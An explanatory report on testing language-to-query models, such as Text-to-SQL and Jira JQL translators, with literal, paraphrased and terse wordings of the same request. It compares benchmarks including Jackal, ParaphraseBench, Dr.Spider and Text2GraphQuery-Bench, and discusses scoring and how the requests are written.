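# Testing language-to-query models with literal, paraphrased and terse versions of the same request

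## What a language-to-query model does and why wording matters

A language-to-query model is a program, today usually a large language model, that turns a request in ordinary language into a query a computer can run. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey of the field (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), illustrates the task with a table of orders and the question "How many orders were placed in 2023?", which the model should turn into `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023;`. Such models exist because many people who need an answer from a database cannot write the query themselves. They are already in everyday use. For example, Atlassian says its issue tracker, Jira, includes an assistant called Rovo that translates simple prompts into queries that find the user's work items (*Rovo AI features in Jira*).

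People word the same request in many ways, and models handle some wordings better than others. *Jackal* (Frank, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on requests for Jira data. Average accuracy was 89% when the request restated the query clause by clause and 17% when it paraphrased the query freely. This large difference may come from the models or from the test, for instance if the paraphrases no longer ask for quite the same thing.

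### Query languages, schemas and gold queries

A formal query language has a fixed grammar, and a valid query has one meaning for a given set of data. SQL is the standard language for databases made of tables, Cypher is used for databases made of linked nodes, and the Jira Query Language (JQL) searches the records that Jira calls issues or, in newer terminology, work items. JQL is the simplest of the three to read. According to Atlassian's *What is advanced search in Jira Cloud?*, its basic unit is the clause, which consists of a field, then an operator, then one or more values or functions. Keywords such as AND join clauses into longer queries.

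The model also needs to know what there is to search. A schema is a description of that: in SQL the tables and their columns, in Jira the fields, the operators each field accepts and, where the list is short, the permitted values. Murali, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Jackal*, a follow-up study on the Jackal benchmark, gave their models a schema with 15 fields. Dave and colleagues put the task for SQL into one line:

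$$\hat{Q} = \arg\max_{Q} \Pr(Q \mid q, S)$$

Here *q* is the question as a string of words, *S* is the schema, and the model returns the query *Q* with the highest probability given both. The formula has no term for what the person meant, so two wordings of the same request are different inputs *q*. Only a test can show whether they lead to equivalent queries.

For such a test, a benchmark pairs each request with a gold query, the formal query that it treats as the correct translation. One gold query from Jackal is short enough to follow all the way through:

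`updated <= -90d AND issuetype in ("Epic")`

An epic in Jira is a large piece of work that groups smaller issues. The first clause selects issues whose last update lies at least 90 days back, the second keeps only epics. Frank and colleagues published four versions of the request, which a language model had written from the query:

- **Literal:** "Updated is less than or equal to 90 days ago", followed by "and issue type is Epic".
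- **Close paraphrase:** "I'm checking for epics that haven't been updated in the last 90 days", plus a reason (the speaker wants to spot old items that need attention or could be closed).
- **Loose paraphrase:** "Large-scale tasks that haven't been changed in the last three months".
- **Terse:** "Epics inactive for 90+ days".

### What the model has to work out

Laid against the gold query, piece by piece, the versions give very different amounts of help.

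| Piece of the gold query | Literal | Close paraphrase | Loose paraphrase | Terse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `updated` | Updated | updated | changed | inactive |
| `<=` | less than or equal to | haven't … in the last | haven't … in the last | for … + |
| `-90d` | 90 days ago | 90 days | three months | 90 days |
| `AND` | and | (no word) | (no word) | (no word) |
| `issuetype` | issue type | (no word) | (no word) | (no word) |
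| `"Epic"` | Epic | epics | Large-scale tasks | Epics |

Matching words in a request to the tables, columns or fields they refer to is called schema linking. The literal version needs almost no linking, since "Updated" and "issue type" differ from the field names only by a capital letter and a space. "Changed" is harder because the schema has three date fields, for creation, last update and resolution, and the model has to select the one for last update. The word is also slightly misleading, because JQL has an operator named CHANGED, which Atlassian's *JQL fields* lists as supported for fields such as status and assignee but not for `updated`. "Inactive" is even further from the field name and could also describe an issue's status. Only the literal version mentions issue types, so in the other versions the model must identify an epic as one.

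Value grounding is the corresponding job for data. It matches words in the request to the exact values stored in the database. Three of the versions contain the stored value "Epic" or its plural, but the loose paraphrase uses "large-scale tasks" instead. The schema that Murali and colleagues describe lists both Epic and Task among the issue types, so the most obvious match, Task, is wrong. To choose Epic, the model has to know from elsewhere that epics are Jira's large units of work.

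The prompt lists the 15 issue types, but some Jira fields have too many values to list, and the values differ from one installation to the next. Murali and colleagues describe a request about "data structures and their operations", for which the stored component name is "Core: Containers and Algorithms". The prompt includes none of the more than 200 component names, and the model can't work out the exact name from a good command of English alone.

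The model must also ground dates. JQL expresses relative dates as weeks, days, hours or minutes before the present and has no unit for months. If a model turns "three months" into `-3m`, the query is valid but covers the last three minutes.

Choosing the operator is harder than it looks. People tend to describe staleness with a negative, such as "nothing has happened in the last 90 days." The model can keep the negative, since JQL allows NOT in front of clauses grouped in parentheses, or it can do as the gold query does and require that the last update fall on or before the cutoff. If it keeps "updated in the last 90 days" but loses the negation, it writes `>=` and returns roughly the epics that the user did not want. The literal version avoids this problem by spelling out the operator, but it makes sense only as a word-for-word reading of the code. In ordinary speech, an update "less than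 90 days ago" is a recent one, so a person who took the literal version at face value would look for the opposite of what the gold query returns.

Combining the clauses is easy here because there are only two and both must hold. The literal version joins them with "and", while the other versions express one clause as a noun and the other as a description of that noun. With more clauses, grouping starts to matter. Atlassian gives the example of a search for all resolved items in one project plus everything assigned to one administrator, which uses parentheses to group the clauses.

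On the literal version, the model mostly has to get the spelling and punctuation right, such as writing `issuetype` as one word, writing `-90d` for "90 days ago", and putting brackets and quotation marks around the value. A high score on literal requests shows that the model can write correct JQL syntax. It is weak evidence about schema linking or value grounding, because the request already names the fields and values.

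### Judging the answer by its results

A model might answer the epics request with `issuetype = Epic AND updated <= -90d`. The text differs from the gold query, but the result cannot. For this reason benchmarks usually run both queries and compare what comes back. Execution accuracy is the share of generated queries that return the same result as the gold query:

$$\mathrm{Acc_{ex}} = \frac{N_{\mathrm{ex}}}{N}$$

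where *N* is the number of requests and *N*<sub>ex</sub> the number for which the results agree. This is the definition that Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *Seq2SQL*, used for their benchmark WikiSQL. In Jackal, "the same result" means the same set of issue keys, the identifiers that Jira gives its records.

Scoring queries by comparing their text would be especially misleading in a study of wording, because many different structures can be correct translations of one question, and a text comparison would count those differences as errors. *SQLStructEval* (2026) reports that, for GPT-5-mini, at least one paraphrase changed the most frequent structure of the generated SQL on 180 of 200 questions. Across the paraphrases, GPT-5-mini produced an average of about 13 distinct structures per question, compared with 1.5 for Gemini-3-Pro.

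Execution accuracy errs in the other direction because a wrong query can return the right result by luck, as Zhong and colleagues pointed out when they introduced the metric. Counting names and counting social security numbers are different requests, but they give the same total as long as no two people with different names share a number. Likewise, a model that puts the cutoff for the epics at 84 days will pass if no epic was last updated between 84 and 90 days ago.

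### The inference from scores to wording

Software testers have long had a way to test programs whose correct output they don't know. Ma and Wang (2020), in *MT-Teql*, explain it with the sine function. A tester may not know the value of sin(*x*) for an arbitrary *x*, but it must equal sin(π − *x*), so a program that returns different numbers for the two has a bug. Ma and Wang applied this method to SQL. Two requests with the same meaning should yield consistent queries, so a model that answers them differently has a fault, whichever answer is right. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had already applied the same idea to language models in general with their CheckList method, because accuracy on held-out data often overestimates how well a model performs. CheckList includes an invariance test, which the textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes as changing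 the input in a way that doesn't affect the correct answer and expecting the prediction to stay the same.

Benchmarks with several versions per request include a gold query, so they can show which wording a model gets wrong as well as whether its answers disagree. If two versions ask for the same thing, the same queries are correct for both. If the model succeeds on one and fails on the other, it has responded to something other than what they ask for, and only the wording differed. One such pair proves little, because a model may answer an identical request differently on two runs, but a consistent difference over many gold queries is stronger evidence that wording affects the model's answers.

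Failing on a reworded request shows that a model depends on the wording, but passing doesn't show how the model succeeded. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, makes the stronger claim that a model's ability to reconstruct a meaning in various forms is evidence that it represents that meaning. Comparing versions of a request requires only the inference from failure.

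All of this holds on two conditions, equal meaning and fair scoring.

It is hard to reword a request without changing its meaning, as the epics example shows. Three calendar months last between 89 and 92 days, so "three months" and "90 days" can pick out slightly different issues. "Large-scale tasks" is more ambiguous, because a reader who knows Jira may think of epics, while another would reasonably look for big items of the type Task. Terse versions can lose whole clauses. Another of Jackal's gold queries has five clauses, covering the date of the last update, a word in the description, the affected version, the resolution and the issue type. Its terse version, "Unresolved issues with error in description", covers only two. No model could recover the other three from those words, so the request is to blame for a failure there.

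Two wordings of a request are equivalent if the same query correctly answers both on the given database, even if the wordings are not synonymous. For example, *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) replaced "dog" with "puppy" in a question about pets. The two words differ in meaning, but the database has a value for dogs and none for puppies, so the gold query stayed correct.

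A fair scorer accepts correct queries and rejects wrong ones equally reliably at every level of wording. Comparing a query's text with the gold query rejects many correct queries. Frank and colleagues found that about half of the generated queries returned the right result, while fewer than one in a thousand matched the gold query character for character. Text comparison would have scored every level near zero, leaving almost no gap between them. Execution accuracy avoids this problem by comparing results, although wrong queries that happen to return the right result may not be equally common at each level.

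### Why earlier benchmarks could not run this test

When a test has only one wording for each query, testers cannot separate the difficulty of the query from the difficulty of the wording. Suppose a model does well on questions that name the database's columns and badly on questions that do not. The second group may simply contain harder queries. To measure the effect of wording, testers need to vary the wording of the same query.

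WikiSQL came close to one wording per query. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) counts 80,654 questions in it for 77,840 distinct queries. Each question began as a template filled in from a randomly generated SQL query, and a crowdworker then paraphrased it. The Spider benchmark, from the same paper, has 10,181 questions for 5,693 queries because annotators added a paraphrase to some questions. They did this for variety and did not sort the wordings by their distance from the query. Older collections had more rewordings, some four to ten per query, but these were meant to enlarge the data. In those collections, the same query could also appear in both the training and the test questions, so a model could score well by memorising it.

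Spider also keeps its wording easy, which is defensible because it was designed to test complex queries on unfamiliar databases. It excludes vague questions and questions that need outside knowledge, such as knowing that an employee who "reports to" John has John as manager. It replaces abbreviated column names like "stu_id" with ordinary words. It also supplies the values for each query, so the task doesn't test value grounding.

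Gan and colleagues observed that most questions in WikiSQL and Spider contain the explicit names of the tables and columns. They replaced those names with synonyms and left Spider's gold queries unchanged. The best of the four models they tested fell from 69.7% to 48.2%, measured by matching the parts of the query rather than its results. Those models are long out of date, but keeping the queries fixed while changing the wording was the right design. Four years later, Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, still found that benchmarks rarely addressed variation in wording in a systematic or controlled way.

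## Choosing which levels of wording to test

A builder who keeps the gold queries fixed still has to decide how the requests should differ. Gan and colleagues changed only the words for tables and columns. Other builders also rearrange sentences, shorten them, or replace a precise request with the purpose behind it. If two versions differ in both vocabulary and length, the builder can't tell from the scores which difference caused a drop in accuracy.

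Four published schemes cover most of the options. ParaphraseBench and Dr.Spider sort wordings by the kind of change, while Text2GraphQuery-Bench and Jackal sort them roughly by how much they differ from the query.

### Categories of linguistic change

ParaphraseBench is the oldest of the four. Utama, Weir and colleagues (2018) published it in *DBPal* to test their own system, also called DBPal, for querying databases in ordinary language. Its database is a single table of hospital patients, with columns such as diagnosis, length of stay and age. Each request falls into one of six categories.

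| Category | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Nothing: the request follows the SQL directly | "What is the average length of stay of patients where age is 80?" |
| Syntactic | Order of the parts | "Where age is 80, what is the average length of stay of patients?" |
| Morphological | Forms of words | "the averaged length of stay of patients where age equaled 80" |
| Lexical | Individual words and phrases | "the mean length of stay of patients where age is 80 years" |
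| Semantic | Expressions with a similar meaning | "the average length of stay of patients older than 80" |
| Missing information | Some words drop out | "the average stay of patients who are 80" |

This report calls the naive request a literal version. The semantic example is flawed because it refers to patients older than 80 instead of patients aged 80. A model that translated it faithfully would write `age > 80` and get a different average.

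The example of "missing information" still contains both the quantity and the condition. It leaves out the word "age" and part of the column name "length of stay", which a reader can easily supply. Utama and colleagues give a similar case elsewhere in the paper, "patients with flu" for "patients diagnosed with flu". Despite its name, the category therefore tests schema linking with fewer clues rather than incomplete requests.

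DBPal, a recurrent neural network of a kind that large language models have since displaced, scored as follows:

| Naive | Syntactic | Morphological | Lexical | Semantic | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96.5% | 94.7% | 86.0% | 75.4% | 57.9% | 36.8% |

Reordering the sentence made almost no difference, but removing words that pointed to columns lowered the score by 60 percentage points. Utama and colleagues also tested two rival systems, neither of which reached 20% in any category. We can learn little about wording from those results, since both systems failed most of the naive requests too.

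DBPal's scores may reflect how well its training data imitated each change in wording, rather than how hard each change is. Utama and colleagues generated that data from templates with syntactic, lexical and morphological variants, then swapped in synonyms and deleted words at random. The test set is also small. The paper reports 290 pairs of request and query in total, whereas the project page, DataManagementLab's *ParaphraseBench*, describes 57 queries in six wordings each, which makes 342. The published percentages fit 57 requests per category, so the difference between naive and syntactic requests is a single request.

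### Categories drawn from people's own paraphrases

The ParaphraseBench categories could apply to any English sentence. In *Dr.Spider*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023) wanted categories specific to database questions, and they began by looking at how people reword such questions. They had crowdworkers paraphrase 100 questions from Spider five times each. The workers saw a short description of each database instead of its schema, which left them freer to use their own words. Only 270 of the 500 paraphrases kept the meaning of the original.

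Chang and colleagues then compared each of the 270 reworded requests with its original, looking at words that signal an SQL operation such as sorting or counting, words that name a column, and words that give a value. This produced nine categories.

| Category | What the paraphrase does | Original | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword-synonym | Rewords an SQL operation | "the highest number of flights" | "the most flights" |
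| Keyword-carrier | Implies an operation through a stock phrase | "the number of singers in each concert" | "how many singers are in each" |
| Column-synonym | Rewords a column name | "whose hometown is not" | "who were not born in" |
| Column-carrier | Implies a column through a stock phrase | "Show the name of teachers" | "Which teachers" |
| Column-attribute | Implies a column through a comparison | "has worked the greatest number of year" | "has worked the longest" |
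| Column-value | Implies a column through its value | "do not own cats as pets" | "don't own cats" |
| Value-synonym | Rewords a value | "10 flights" | "ten flights" |
| Multitype | Combines several of these changes | "number of pets owned by students who are older than 20" | "How many pets are owned by students over 20?" |
| Others | Changes only the rest of the sentence | "the singer who have a song having 'Hey' in its name" | "Which singers have 'Hey' in their song's name?" |

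The categories are meant for diagnosis. If a model loses accuracy mainly on value synonyms, its developers know to look at value grounding. Every Dr.Spider paraphrase rewrites a whole sentence, which might itself reduce accuracy, so "Others" serves as a control group for estimating that loss. The accuracy of Picard, then the strongest model on Spider, fell only from 79.6% to 78.3% on "Others", but from 72.5% to 53.0% on value synonyms.

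Not every question suits every category. For example, a question that mentions no stored value has none to reword. The categories therefore contain different questions, and some sets are harder than others even in their original wording. A benchmark with categories like these needs the original wording of each question as its own baseline. After rewording, Picard's score fell 2.5 points on column-attribute questions, from 58.8% to 56.3%, and 22 points on column-carrier questions, from 86.9% to 64.9%. Without the original scores, the column-attribute category would look harder, even though rewording lowered its score much less.

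Even here, the full value-synonym example is wrong, because rewording "Find all airlines" as "Show the number of airlines" changes the request from a list to a count.

### Levels from the query to the user's purpose

*Text2GraphQuery-Bench* (Lyu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) contains requests at three levels of abstraction. The benchmark covers Cypher and two newer languages for querying graphs of linked nodes, GQL and SQL/PGQ. Requests at the syntactic level name the parts of the graph explicitly, as in "List 'Entity' that were incorporated on '23-MAR-2006'." Requests at the logical level keep the same logic but drop the technical terms, as in "List entities incorporated in March 23, 2006." Requests at the business level describe an analytical goal, as in "Analyze company incorporation trends over 2026."

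The last example is a different request, because a query that lists the companies founded on one day in 2006 can't show a trend over any year, let alone 2026. The source of the levels may explain the shift. Lyu and colleagues adapted them from a model of what written descriptions of charts contain, and a description of a chart's trend contains different information from a description of its axes. Levels of that kind distinguish things a person might say about the same data, so they don't guarantee different wordings of the same request.

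Lyu and colleagues partly deal with this by testing business-level requests with and without a short note that supplies missing facts, such as that a "high" rating means 4.0 or more. The comparison shows how much of the difficulty comes from information that the request leaves out.

Jackal's four styles range from a reading of the code to a label of a few words. The table shows them for one gold query, which finds user stories (short descriptions of something a user wants from the software) that are recent and unassigned:

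`created >= -4w AND assignee is EMPTY AND issuetype in ("User Story")`

| Jackal's name | Level in this report | Average length | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantically Exact | Literal | 22.6 words | "Created is within the last 4 weeks, assignee is empty", and so on |
| Long NL | Close paraphrase, with added context | 42.8 words | "user stories that have been created in the last four weeks" but have no assignee, "so we can make sure nothing important is slipping" |
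| Semantically Similar | Loose paraphrase | 20.2 words | "Stories added in the last month that haven't been assigned to anyone yet" |
| Short NL | Terse | 6.7 words | "Unassigned user stories created in last 4 weeks" |

Long NL (natural language) is the nearest of the four to a close paraphrase, because it states every condition in an ordinary sentence and keeps most of Jira's terms. However, Frank and colleagues also had the language model that wrote these requests include context or reasoning. The model being tested may ignore this extra material, but it could also do better because the purpose is clearer, or worse because it turns a remark about things slipping through the cracks into another condition. Scores on Long NL can't separate these effects from the effect of the paraphrase.

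### What each category or level changes

The table below compares each category or level with the most literal wording in its scheme or, for Dr.Spider, with the original Spider question. It is based on the definitions and printed examples, but individual requests vary.

| Category or level | Names from the schema | Stored values | Sentence structure | Length | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
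| **ParaphraseBench** | | | | | |
| Syntactic | Same | Same | New order | Same | All |
| Morphological | Same | Same | Same | Same | All |
| Lexical | Can change | Same | Same | Similar | All |
| Semantic | Can disappear | Same | Can change | Often shorter | All, in intent |
| Missing information | Partly absent | Same | Can change | Shorter | All, some implied |
| **Dr.Spider** | | | | | |
| Keyword categories | Mostly same | Mostly same | Can change | Similar | All |
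| Column categories | New or implied | Mostly same | Can change | Often shorter | All |
| Value-synonym | Mostly same | New | Can change | Similar | All |
| Others | Same | Same | New | Similar | All |
| **Text2GraphQuery-Bench** | | | | | |
| Logical | Plainer form | Plainer form | New | 44% shorter | All |
| Business | Often absent | Often absent | New | 39% shorter | Often incomplete |
| **Jackal** | | | | | |
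| Long NL | Mostly same | Mostly same | New | 89% longer | All, plus a reason |
| Semantically Similar | New | New | New | 11% shorter | All, in intent |
| Short NL | Partly same | Often same | Phrase | 70% shorter | Often incomplete |

The Dr.Spider categories come closest to changing one thing at a time, and its control group accounts for much of the remaining variation. In Jackal, every step away from the literal version changes several things at once. The loose paraphrase replaces the field names, the values and the sentence structure, so any of these changes may explain why a model fails on it.

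Steps within one scheme can also change different aspects of the wording. In Text2GraphQuery-Bench, moving from the syntactic to the logical level cuts the average length from 40 to 23, while the total vocabulary barely grows, from 1,363 to 1,422 words. The next step, to the business level, leaves the length almost unchanged but nearly doubles the vocabulary to 2,577. Specific values also begin to disappear at that step. Experts who checked the levels almost always recognised them, and the one notable confusion, between logical and business requests, arose when filter values were missing. Equal falls in accuracy at the two steps would therefore have quite different explanations.

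### When to use a ladder and when to use separate categories

A ladder of levels suits the practical question of how far users can depart from the database's language before the model's queries become wrong. A company might ask this before deciding whether its staff need to learn Jira's field names. Several aspects of the wording change at once between levels, but that doesn't matter much for this purpose because they also change together when people speak. A person who doesn't know the field names probably doesn't know the exact stored values either. Ladders are also easy to build, since almost any gold query can have a version at every level. The levels then contain the same queries, which avoids the uneven baselines of Dr.Spider.

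The levels of wording have a meaningful order only if each one departs further from the query's wording than the one before, in the same respects, and all of them keep every condition. The literal version, the close paraphrase and the loose paraphrase can meet both requirements. The literal version also acts as a check on the others, because if a model can't produce the query even when the request spells out each clause, its failure on a paraphrase can't be attributed to the paraphrasing.

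Separate categories that each isolate one factor are better for finding out why a model fails. In a test apart from their three levels, Lyu and colleagues replaced schema names with close synonyms and left the rest of the request unchanged. On GQL queries, the average accuracy of the model Qwen3.7-Max fell only from 46.9% to 45.6%, far less than it fell between the levels, so new names alone seem to explain little of the larger fall. The synonyms were mild, though. Lyu and colleagues accepted a synonym only if an automatic similarity measure still matched it to the original name more closely than to any other name in the schema, and they acknowledge that real users would stray further.

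Safarzadeh and colleagues did roughly the reverse. Their paraphrases stay aligned with the schema while the other wording varies, and Llama 3.3 70B still dropped from 77.1% to 66.9% on Spider, a much larger loss than Picard's 1.3 points on the Dr.Spider control group. The two results are compatible because Safarzadeh and colleagues aimed to vary vocabulary as well as structure, but they show that "everything except the schema names" is still a broad category.

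Changing one factor at a time can also miss failures that occur only when changes are combined. A model may cope with an unfamiliar column name or an unfamiliar value alone, then fail when one request contains both, because the familiar one had helped it interpret the other. In the epics example from the previous section, "large-scale tasks" is easier to interpret if the request also mentions the issue type. Dr.Spider's multitype category covers such combinations, but a failure there doesn't show which change caused it. A builder with enough gold queries can use a ladder to measure the overall effect and a few one-factor versions to investigate the steps where accuracy falls.

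### Why terse versions need separate treatment

Terse versions do not belong after loose paraphrases as the last of four levels on a single scale, even though they look like the hardest kind of request. A loose paraphrase changes which words the request uses, while a terse version changes how many it uses and, often, how much information it gives.

In the user story example, the terse version keeps "user stories", "created" and "4 weeks", while the loose paraphrase has "stories", "added" and "month". The terse version is closer to the gold query in vocabulary and still contains all three conditions. Jackal's scores don't follow the supposed order either, since terse versions averaged 26% and loose paraphrases 17%.

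Other terse versions drop whole clauses, as in the earlier five-clause example, or lose a detail within one. For a gold query that selects new features with no update in the last 90 days, Jackal's terse version is "Stale new features", which omits the 90-day cutoff. The matching request for epics, "Epics inactive for 90+ days", includes it. Both requests belong to the same style and have gold queries of the same form, but a model could work out the cutoff from the epics request and would have to guess it for the features request. An average score over the two would therefore reflect both understanding and lucky guesses.

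A builder can vary vocabulary, brevity and completeness separately. "Epics not updated in 90 days" is short, complete and close to Jira's terms. "Big projects untouched for 90 days" is equally short but avoids those terms. Comparing these two phrases tests vocabulary, and comparing the first with a full sentence tests brevity. "Stale epics" keeps the stored value "epic" but omits the cutoff, so asking the user for one may be better than writing any query.

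Incomplete requests still belong in a benchmark, because people write them. In *Towards More Realistic Natural Language Queries in Text-to-SQL Benchmarks*, Dörschner, Jäkel and Binnig (2026) gave 80 students a rough description of a database and a problem to solve, such as finding researchers to collaborate with, and collected the questions they would ask it. The 887 questions averaged fewer than ten words. About half were ambiguous, meaning that two or more queries with different results could answer them. Some of this ambiguity would not arise in Jira. Dörschner and colleagues counted "Which publications were released in 2025?" as ambiguous because it doesn't specify which columns to return, whereas a JQL search returns whole issues. Vague conditions such as "old" and "new" employees would be ambiguous in any query language.

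The students' vocabulary, by contrast, stayed close to what they had read. The description used a slightly unusual German word for "manager", *Führungskraft*, and about 85% of the students' references to managers repeated it. For every other entity that Dörschner and colleagues examined, at least 60% of references used the word from the description. People who had never seen a description might choose other words, but Jira users see many of its field names and values every day. Their requests may well be short, incomplete and full of Jira's terms, and so would be more like Jackal's terse versions than its loose paraphrases.

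## Writing the versions of each request

After choosing the levels, a builder needs gold queries and matching requests. The builder can generate the queries first and describe them in words, or collect questions from people and write a query for each. Starting from queries is cheaper and gives more control, but it risks producing requests for information nobody wants, in words nobody would use.

### How Jackal turns queries into requests

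Frank and colleagues started with queries of two to five clauses, which a program generated by combining conditions on the fields of a live Jira installation with over 200,000 issues. For fields with a fixed list of values, such as issue type or priority, a condition could name several values. Hand-written rules then removed combinations that seemed contradictory, such as unassigned issues marked as fixed, or incoherent, such as low-priority bugs with blocker severity.

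Frank and colleagues ran every remaining query and discarded those that returned no issues. This protects the scoring, because if a gold query returns nothing, any wrong query that also returns nothing counts as correct. But it also excludes searches in which the user hopes to find nothing, such as a manager's check for unresolved blockers the day before a release.

This left 100,000 queries. A language model, which Frank and colleagues do not name, then wrote the requests using four prompts, one per style. Each prompt contained an instruction, two worked examples and the query.

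| Prompt | Instruction to the writing model | One of the worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Semantically Exact (literal) | Follow the query's wording, order and logic, and add nothing | `priority = "P1: Critical"` becomes "Priority is P1: Critical" |
| Long NL (close paraphrase with context) | Write a longer sentence or a paragraph, with reasons someone might give aloud, and vary the style | `created >= -5d AND project = PYSIDE` becomes a wish to see recent PYSIDE issues and "what's newly come in" |
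| Semantically Similar (loose paraphrase) | Express the same intent without the query's field names or values; be creative but accurate | `resolution = Duplicate` becomes "Issues already reported before" |
| Short NL (terse) | Write just a few words, as minimal and direct as possible | `project = QDS AND priority = "P0: Blocker"` becomes "QDS blockers" |

Only the literal and loose prompts include an instruction to preserve the query's logic or accuracy. The terse prompt specifies a few words however many conditions the query has, and one of its two examples has two conditions while the other has one. The model had no guidance on how to fit five conditions into a short phrase, which may explain why some terse versions leave conditions out.

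With the loose prompt, the model can't always avoid stored values, because many have no synonyms and leaving them out would lose the condition. In a later set of loose paraphrases by Murali and colleagues, the value "6.4.0 Beta1" becomes "the first beta of version 6.4.0", which still contains the version number. A request about versions therefore stays closer to the database's wording than a request about epics, although both belong to the same level. One of the prompt's examples also changes the meaning slightly by rewording the status "Open" as "still in progress", since many Jira projects have a separate In Progress status.

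### Queries nobody would ask

Hand-written rules can remove contradictions, but it's hard to write rules that identify which combinations of conditions serve a purpose. Jackal uses 15 fields. If each condition is on a different field, there are 105 possible pairs of fields and 3,003 possible sets of five. A person could review all the pairs but would struggle to review all the larger sets, and two conditions that make sense together may be pointless once the program adds a third.

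The five-clause query from the first section, for example, selects only epics, user stories, tasks and sub-tasks that are unresolved, have not been updated since the start of 2025, mention an error in the description and name an affected version. Murali and colleagues explain in the instructions for their own system that the affected version is the one in which someone found a bug, yet the four issue types leave out bugs. It is hard to imagine who would want that list. The writing model's Long NL version ends by explaining that the search helps the speaker find older, error-related issues that may need attention, but a person with that aim would want to see the bugs first.

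Conditions on text produce other odd queries. Murali and colleagues describe gold queries that search issue titles for the word "bug", written `summary ~ "bug"`. When the request simply mentions "bugs", a model will sensibly write `issuetype = Bug` and fail. The choice between searching the title and searching the description is also arbitrary in Jackal. Someone who wants issues that mention crashes seldom cares where the word appears, so a query written for that person would search both fields:

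`(summary ~ "crash" OR description ~ "crash")`

If the gold query searches only the description, this more useful query will usually fail too.

Odd gold queries lower scores on loose paraphrases and terse versions more than on literal versions. The literal version names the field, so a model can reproduce even a pointless query by following the words. When a looser request leaves the choice of field to the model, a model with good judgement will write the query a person would probably have wanted, and be marked wrong because it differs from the gold query. This widens the gap between versions even if the model handles wording well. Murali and colleagues found that confusion over "bugs" caused the largest group of failures on loose paraphrases, and they attribute it to a convention of the dataset rather than a genuine error by their system.

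### Starting from questions

The ten text-to-SQL benchmarks that Dörschner and colleagues compared differ in whether the questions or the SQL queries came first. For WikiSQL, Spider 2.0, BEAVER and Ambrosia, the builders started from queries and had people describe them, sometimes with a language model's help. For BIRD, KaggleDBQA, SParC and CoSQL, people asked questions before the SQL was written. Spider's annotators wrote questions and queries together, and AmbiQT reuses Spider's questions. Dörschner and colleagues argue that writing a question with its SQL already in mind makes the question sound like SQL, so they expect this problem in Spider as well as in the benchmarks that started from queries.

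Tomova, Hofmann and Mäder (2022), in *SEOSS-Queries*, started by writing questions about the issue tracker and code history of the open-source project Apache Pig, data much like Jackal's. To find out what information developers and researchers need, they used published studies, typical uses of issue trackers and comments on the issues of 33 projects. From these they drew up 166 questions, such as who is working on a particular issue, and wrote an SQL query for each. When several queries could answer a question, they discussed the options and chose one.

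The questions have a recognisable purpose, but their wording isn't spontaneous. Tomova and colleagues first phrased each question with the exact names of the tables and columns. They then wrote three other "specific" wordings, which keep those names, and three "non-specific" ones, which use synonyms or less direct expressions, such as "Who is responsible for" instead of "Assigned". Some wordings have no verb, such as "Any critical or blocking issues". Each query has seven wordings, for a total of 1,162 requests.

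Tomova and colleagues used sensible questions, with both the specific and non-specific wordings written by people. They tested RatSQL, a model that predates today's large language models, on 27 queries it had not seen in training. Its output matched the gold query for 52% of the specific wordings and 28% of the non-specific ones. The sample is small and the model is old, but a gap can evidently appear without Jackal's randomly assembled queries or machine-written requests.

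Some test builders can use queries that people have already written. *Text-to-SQL in the Wild* (2021) presents 12,023 pairs of requests and SQL queries from real use of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. These pairs reflect what people wanted to know, but a builder who wants to compare literal, paraphrased and terse versions of each request still has to write the missing ones.

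A pipeline can also combine the two orders. *PIPE-Cypher* (Ranganath and Raghavendra, 2026) describes one that fills query templates with stored values after checking that those values produce results. A company can guide it with customer questions or analysts' query logs. In a test on two public graph databases, the pipeline accepted 3,000 of 4,925 candidate examples. The templates make the questions more orderly but also repetitive. A random selection of accepted examples had only about six distinct query patterns per 100, and selecting for variety raised this to between 13 and 14. Most of the questions about particular entities also quote the stored values exactly, so they do little to test value grounding.

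A builder who starts from questions still has to describe queries, because a literal version by definition puts the gold query into words. A sensible order is to collect questions, agree on a gold query for each, keep the original question as one version and write the literal version from the query. The builder can then decide which level the original question fits and write versions for the missing levels.

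### What the writer sees

Frank and colleagues gave the writing model only the query. That is enough for a literal version, but a writer of loose paraphrases also needs to know what else is in the database. Without the list of issue types, the writer can't check whether "large-scale tasks" fits another type better than Epic. The writer may also not know what the names in the query stand for. For example, the key QTBUG refers to the bug tracker of the Qt software framework, but one loose paraphrase in Murali and colleagues' paper calls it "the QT-BUG initiative", which a Qt developer would be unlikely to say.

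Showing the writer the schema helps with both problems, but it also gives the writer vocabulary to copy. In the study by Dörschner and colleagues, the students mostly repeated the words of the database description. The builders of KaggleDBQA tried to prevent copying by replacing the column names with descriptions, but Dörschner and colleagues suspect that writers then copy the descriptions. They suggest dividing the writers into groups and describing the database to each group in different words, so that the copied vocabulary at least differs between groups.

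For loose paraphrases, a builder could hide the schema from the writer, then check each new phrase against fields and values other than the one it paraphrases. This would catch many accidental matches without suggesting words to the writer. Lyu and colleagues checked their synonyms in a similar way.

A writer can also work from the original question, as Tomova and colleagues did. The writer can then see what the person wanted to know and doesn't have to invent a reason. But the question may have several interpretations, and a writer who sees only the question may choose a different one from the one the gold query follows. Writers of close and loose paraphrases should therefore also see the gold query, or at least a plain statement of its interpretation.

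### Whether people or a model write

Using a language model to write the requests makes a benchmark of Jackal's size practical. Tomova and colleagues wrote their 1,162 requests by hand to represent how a person would phrase a question, but few teams could write 100,000 that way. A model also applies the same instruction to every query, so differences within a level depend less on who wrote each request.

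However, the model that writes the versions may link words and concepts in the same way as the models being tested. If it writes "large-scale tasks" to mean epics, a closely related model may make the same link when it translates the phrase back into a query. The score would then overstate how well that model handles people's wording. To check for this, a builder can have several models write versions of the same queries and see whether each model scores unusually well on the versions it wrote.

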